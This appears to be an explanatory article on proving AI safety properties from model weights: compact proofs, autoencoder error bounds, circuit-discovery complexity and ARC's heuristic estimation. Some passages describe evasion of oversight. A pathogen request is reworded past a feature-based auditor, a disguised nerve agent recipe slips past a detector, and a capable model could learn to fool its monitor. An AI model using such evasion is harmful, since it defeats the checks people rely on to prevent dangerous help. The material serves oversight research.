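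We can do this only because we know how f and g are related. A trained network also contains many small irregularities that nobody can explain, and a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of them. Suppose 10,000 components each contribute an error of 0.01 in either direction. If the directions are random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 1, but in the worst case it is 100.

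Gross and colleagues could replace a product of several matrices in the attention head with a much simpler matrix and lose little accuracy. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why errors in a network don't build up.

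Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) bounds the error after each layer by K times the error before it, plus the error the layer adds. K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.001, the bound after 30 layers is about a million.

### From toy networks to language models

Writing each proof by hand was another obstacle. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how to generate one, in principle, from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations in many layers with a single set of features. The experiments used a 33-million-weight model that writes simple children's stories. The error terms were too large to give a useful bound for the whole model, but the bound was informative within one feed-forward layer, which processes each word piece separately.

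*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses larger models but proves something narrower. Researchers often read features from a simpler network that stands in for part of a model, such as a sparse autoencoder. The paper bounds how far the stand-in's output can differ from what it is supposed to reproduce, over a continuous set of activations around a sentence and its variants.

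The attacks show why a worst-case bound is needed. In one example, an auditor who saw the features for a request about culturing a pathogen would have blocked it. After a small change of wording, the main features were about workplace culture, and the same auditor would have let the request through.

On a typical test sentence and its variants, an autoencoder near the start of GPT-2 provably reconstructed every activation with an error below 1. The variants changed the model's own activations by about the same amount. Errors were larger in later layers, and attacks confirmed that this wasn't just a weakness of the proof method. Retraining one autoencoder to make it easier to verify cut its proven error bound by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its 20 strongest features could be proven to stay among the strongest when the wording changed. GPT-2 itself may be part of the cause, since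 replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time.

The method also works on stand-ins for Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion weights. This seems to be roughly the largest scale that such proofs have reached, but the proofs cover the stand-ins one layer at a time and don't cover the model's answers. To cover a whole model, Ladner and Althoff propose proving that every possible output of one block lies within the set of inputs already verified for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the verified set was still about five times too small.

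Other work has proved different properties of a mechanism. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies facts about attention, such as which positions receive the most, that hold under all small changes to one input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits with provable guarantees in vision models. These results can support part of a safety argument, but neither bounds how often a language model gives dangerous help.

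### What the high-level description contributes

In a compact proof, the high-level description guides the search for a proof, but the guarantee comes from the weights. Gross and colleagues needed the idea that larger numbers get more attention to know which cases to group together. If that idea were wrong, the bound would be weak but still true, because the program that computes it is valid for any network of the same design.

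Using a high-level model this way is much safer than inferring the network's safety from a high interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA). It also reduces the problem of contrived alignment maps. The map in Sutter and colleagues' theorem is in effect a list of cases, so a proof based on it would save little or no work compared with checking every input.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test of explanations, since an accurate explanation should give a tighter bound and a simple one a shorter proof. The test works well when the bound is strong, but a weak bound is harder to interpret because the problem may be the proof's algebra rather than the explanation. For the same networks, the sub-cubic proof guarantees 70.2% accuracy with the trick and 34.9% without it.

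Compact proofs don't settle whether high-level variables are causes. Someone who accepts the exclusion argument can still use a high-level description to find a proof while holding that only the weights cause the model's behavior. But certification usually needs both levels, because a proof that ignored all higher-level structure would be too long to run.

### How hard it is to find the structure

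Someone still has to find structure that makes a short proof possible. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied how the work of finding circuits grows with network size and found that many versions of the task are intractable in the worst case.

Suppose we want to find the smallest circuit in a network, meaning the smallest subset of its units that gives the same output as the whole. A network with 50 units has 2⁵⁰ possible subsets, about 10¹⁵. Even for a single input, this problem is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. If the circuit has to work on every input, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit may require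 searching all the inputs for a counterexample. For many of these problems, approximating the answer is also intractable.

Adolfi and colleagues also found easier versions of the problem. We can remove units one at a time until the output for a given input changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit may be far from the smallest, but it gives the right output and contains at least one unit it needs to do so. That may be enough for an engineer who wants somewhere to intervene, but it doesn't support a claim about all inputs.

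Worst-case results include networks built to be as hard to analyze as possible, and training may produce easier ones. For example, all 151 networks in the experiment by Gross and colleagues learned much the same simple method. But that experiment used one small task, so it is weak evidence about language models, and Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether trained networks are easier in general.

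Proving safety from the weights would be even harder if a model's workings were deliberately concealed. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except what it outputs. Studying the finished weights of a network scrambled this way would be hopeless. The center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, hopes to avoid the problem by watching training and recording the network's structure as it forms.

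### Estimates that assume independence

The center's main project is developing heuristic arguments, a compromise between proof and testing. A heuristic argument estimates a network's behaviour from its weights by assuming that quantities are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. It doesn't have to assume that small errors all add up in the same direction, so it can avoid the worst-case sums that ruin many proofs. Gross and colleagues, whose work the center funded, also suggest relaxing proofs in this way to deal with accumulating errors.

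The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains how this could help with rare failures. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring that directly would take about 10¹⁸ random tests, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

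The center aims to estimate even those without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. For example, suppose a unit computes max(0, x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Their sum is normal with variance 2, so the unit's average output is 1/√π, or about 0.564. This calculation doesn't require running the unit, whereas an average over 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.08. In later layers the activations are no longer exactly normal, so the center's method also tracks the most important departures from normality and ignores the rest.

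In 2026 the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported that mechanistic estimation works on plain layered networks with random weights. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of the method beat random sampling across a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic for the same accuracy. The method sometimes estimated the probabilities of rare events to within 30%, even when they were 100 times too small for sampling to measure with similar computation. It often took longer to run than sampling because nobody had optimised the code.

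Trained networks are harder to handle than random ones, because training can make the departures that the method leaves out important. The center has only partial results for trained networks, in a simple two-layer design. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director gives the programme about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes the center's work obsolete. The director also concedes that nobody can yet predict from GPT-5.6's weights how often the model will solve a simple class of maths problems.

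Even a successful heuristic argument doesn't guarantee safety. If the three conditions in the earlier example always occur together, the probability of catastrophe is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Over a billion uses, that is about 1,000 catastrophes instead of practically none. The center accepts that such estimates can be badly wrong, but it expects that whenever one fails, some structure explains the failure, and that adding this structure would correct the estimate. But a developer who hasn't found the structure would have no warning, and training a model to lower its estimated risk could favour models whose dangers lie in connections the estimate leaves out. A developer could use a heuristic estimate as evidence in a safety case, but would need to show how accurate the method had been on similar trained networks where the answer was known.

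The Alignment Research Center thinks a heuristic argument explaining a network could be as large and unreadable as the network itself, because an algorithm would use it, not a person. The developer would still need structure at a higher level than individual weights, but that structure might not correspond to concepts like "refusal" or "deception".

### Defining harm

The task of outputting the largest of four numbers is easy to define formally. To prove that a model never gives harmful answers, someone has to write a mathematical rule that scores every possible answer. But "harmful" is a high-level term, and what it covers depends on the setting. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that no concise set of mathematical rules has captured morality well.

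One way around this is to have a second AI system, which the center calls a catastrophe detector, judge the answers. The detector is a mathematical function, so a theorem can refer to it, but the proof then has to cover the arithmetic of both systems. If the detector fails to flag a nerve agent recipe disguised as a cooking lesson, the theorem can be true while the model gives the recipe to anyone who asks. The center also warns that a model more capable than the detector could learn to fool it.

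The set of inputs needs a definition too. Ladner and Althoff wanted to cover rewordings that keep a sentence's meaning, so they took synonyms from a dictionary database and included every blend of the synonyms' numerical representations. Most of those blends don't correspond to any word, and the set may leave out rewordings that change the sentence's structure.

Some narrower properties don't require a judgement about harm. A developer could try to prove that a model never outputs a particular password, or that its score for refusing never differs from a high-level model's prediction by more than 1.5. That bound could serve as the worst-case error that a safety margin requires. But people would still need to judge whether the high-level model classifies dangerous requests correctly.
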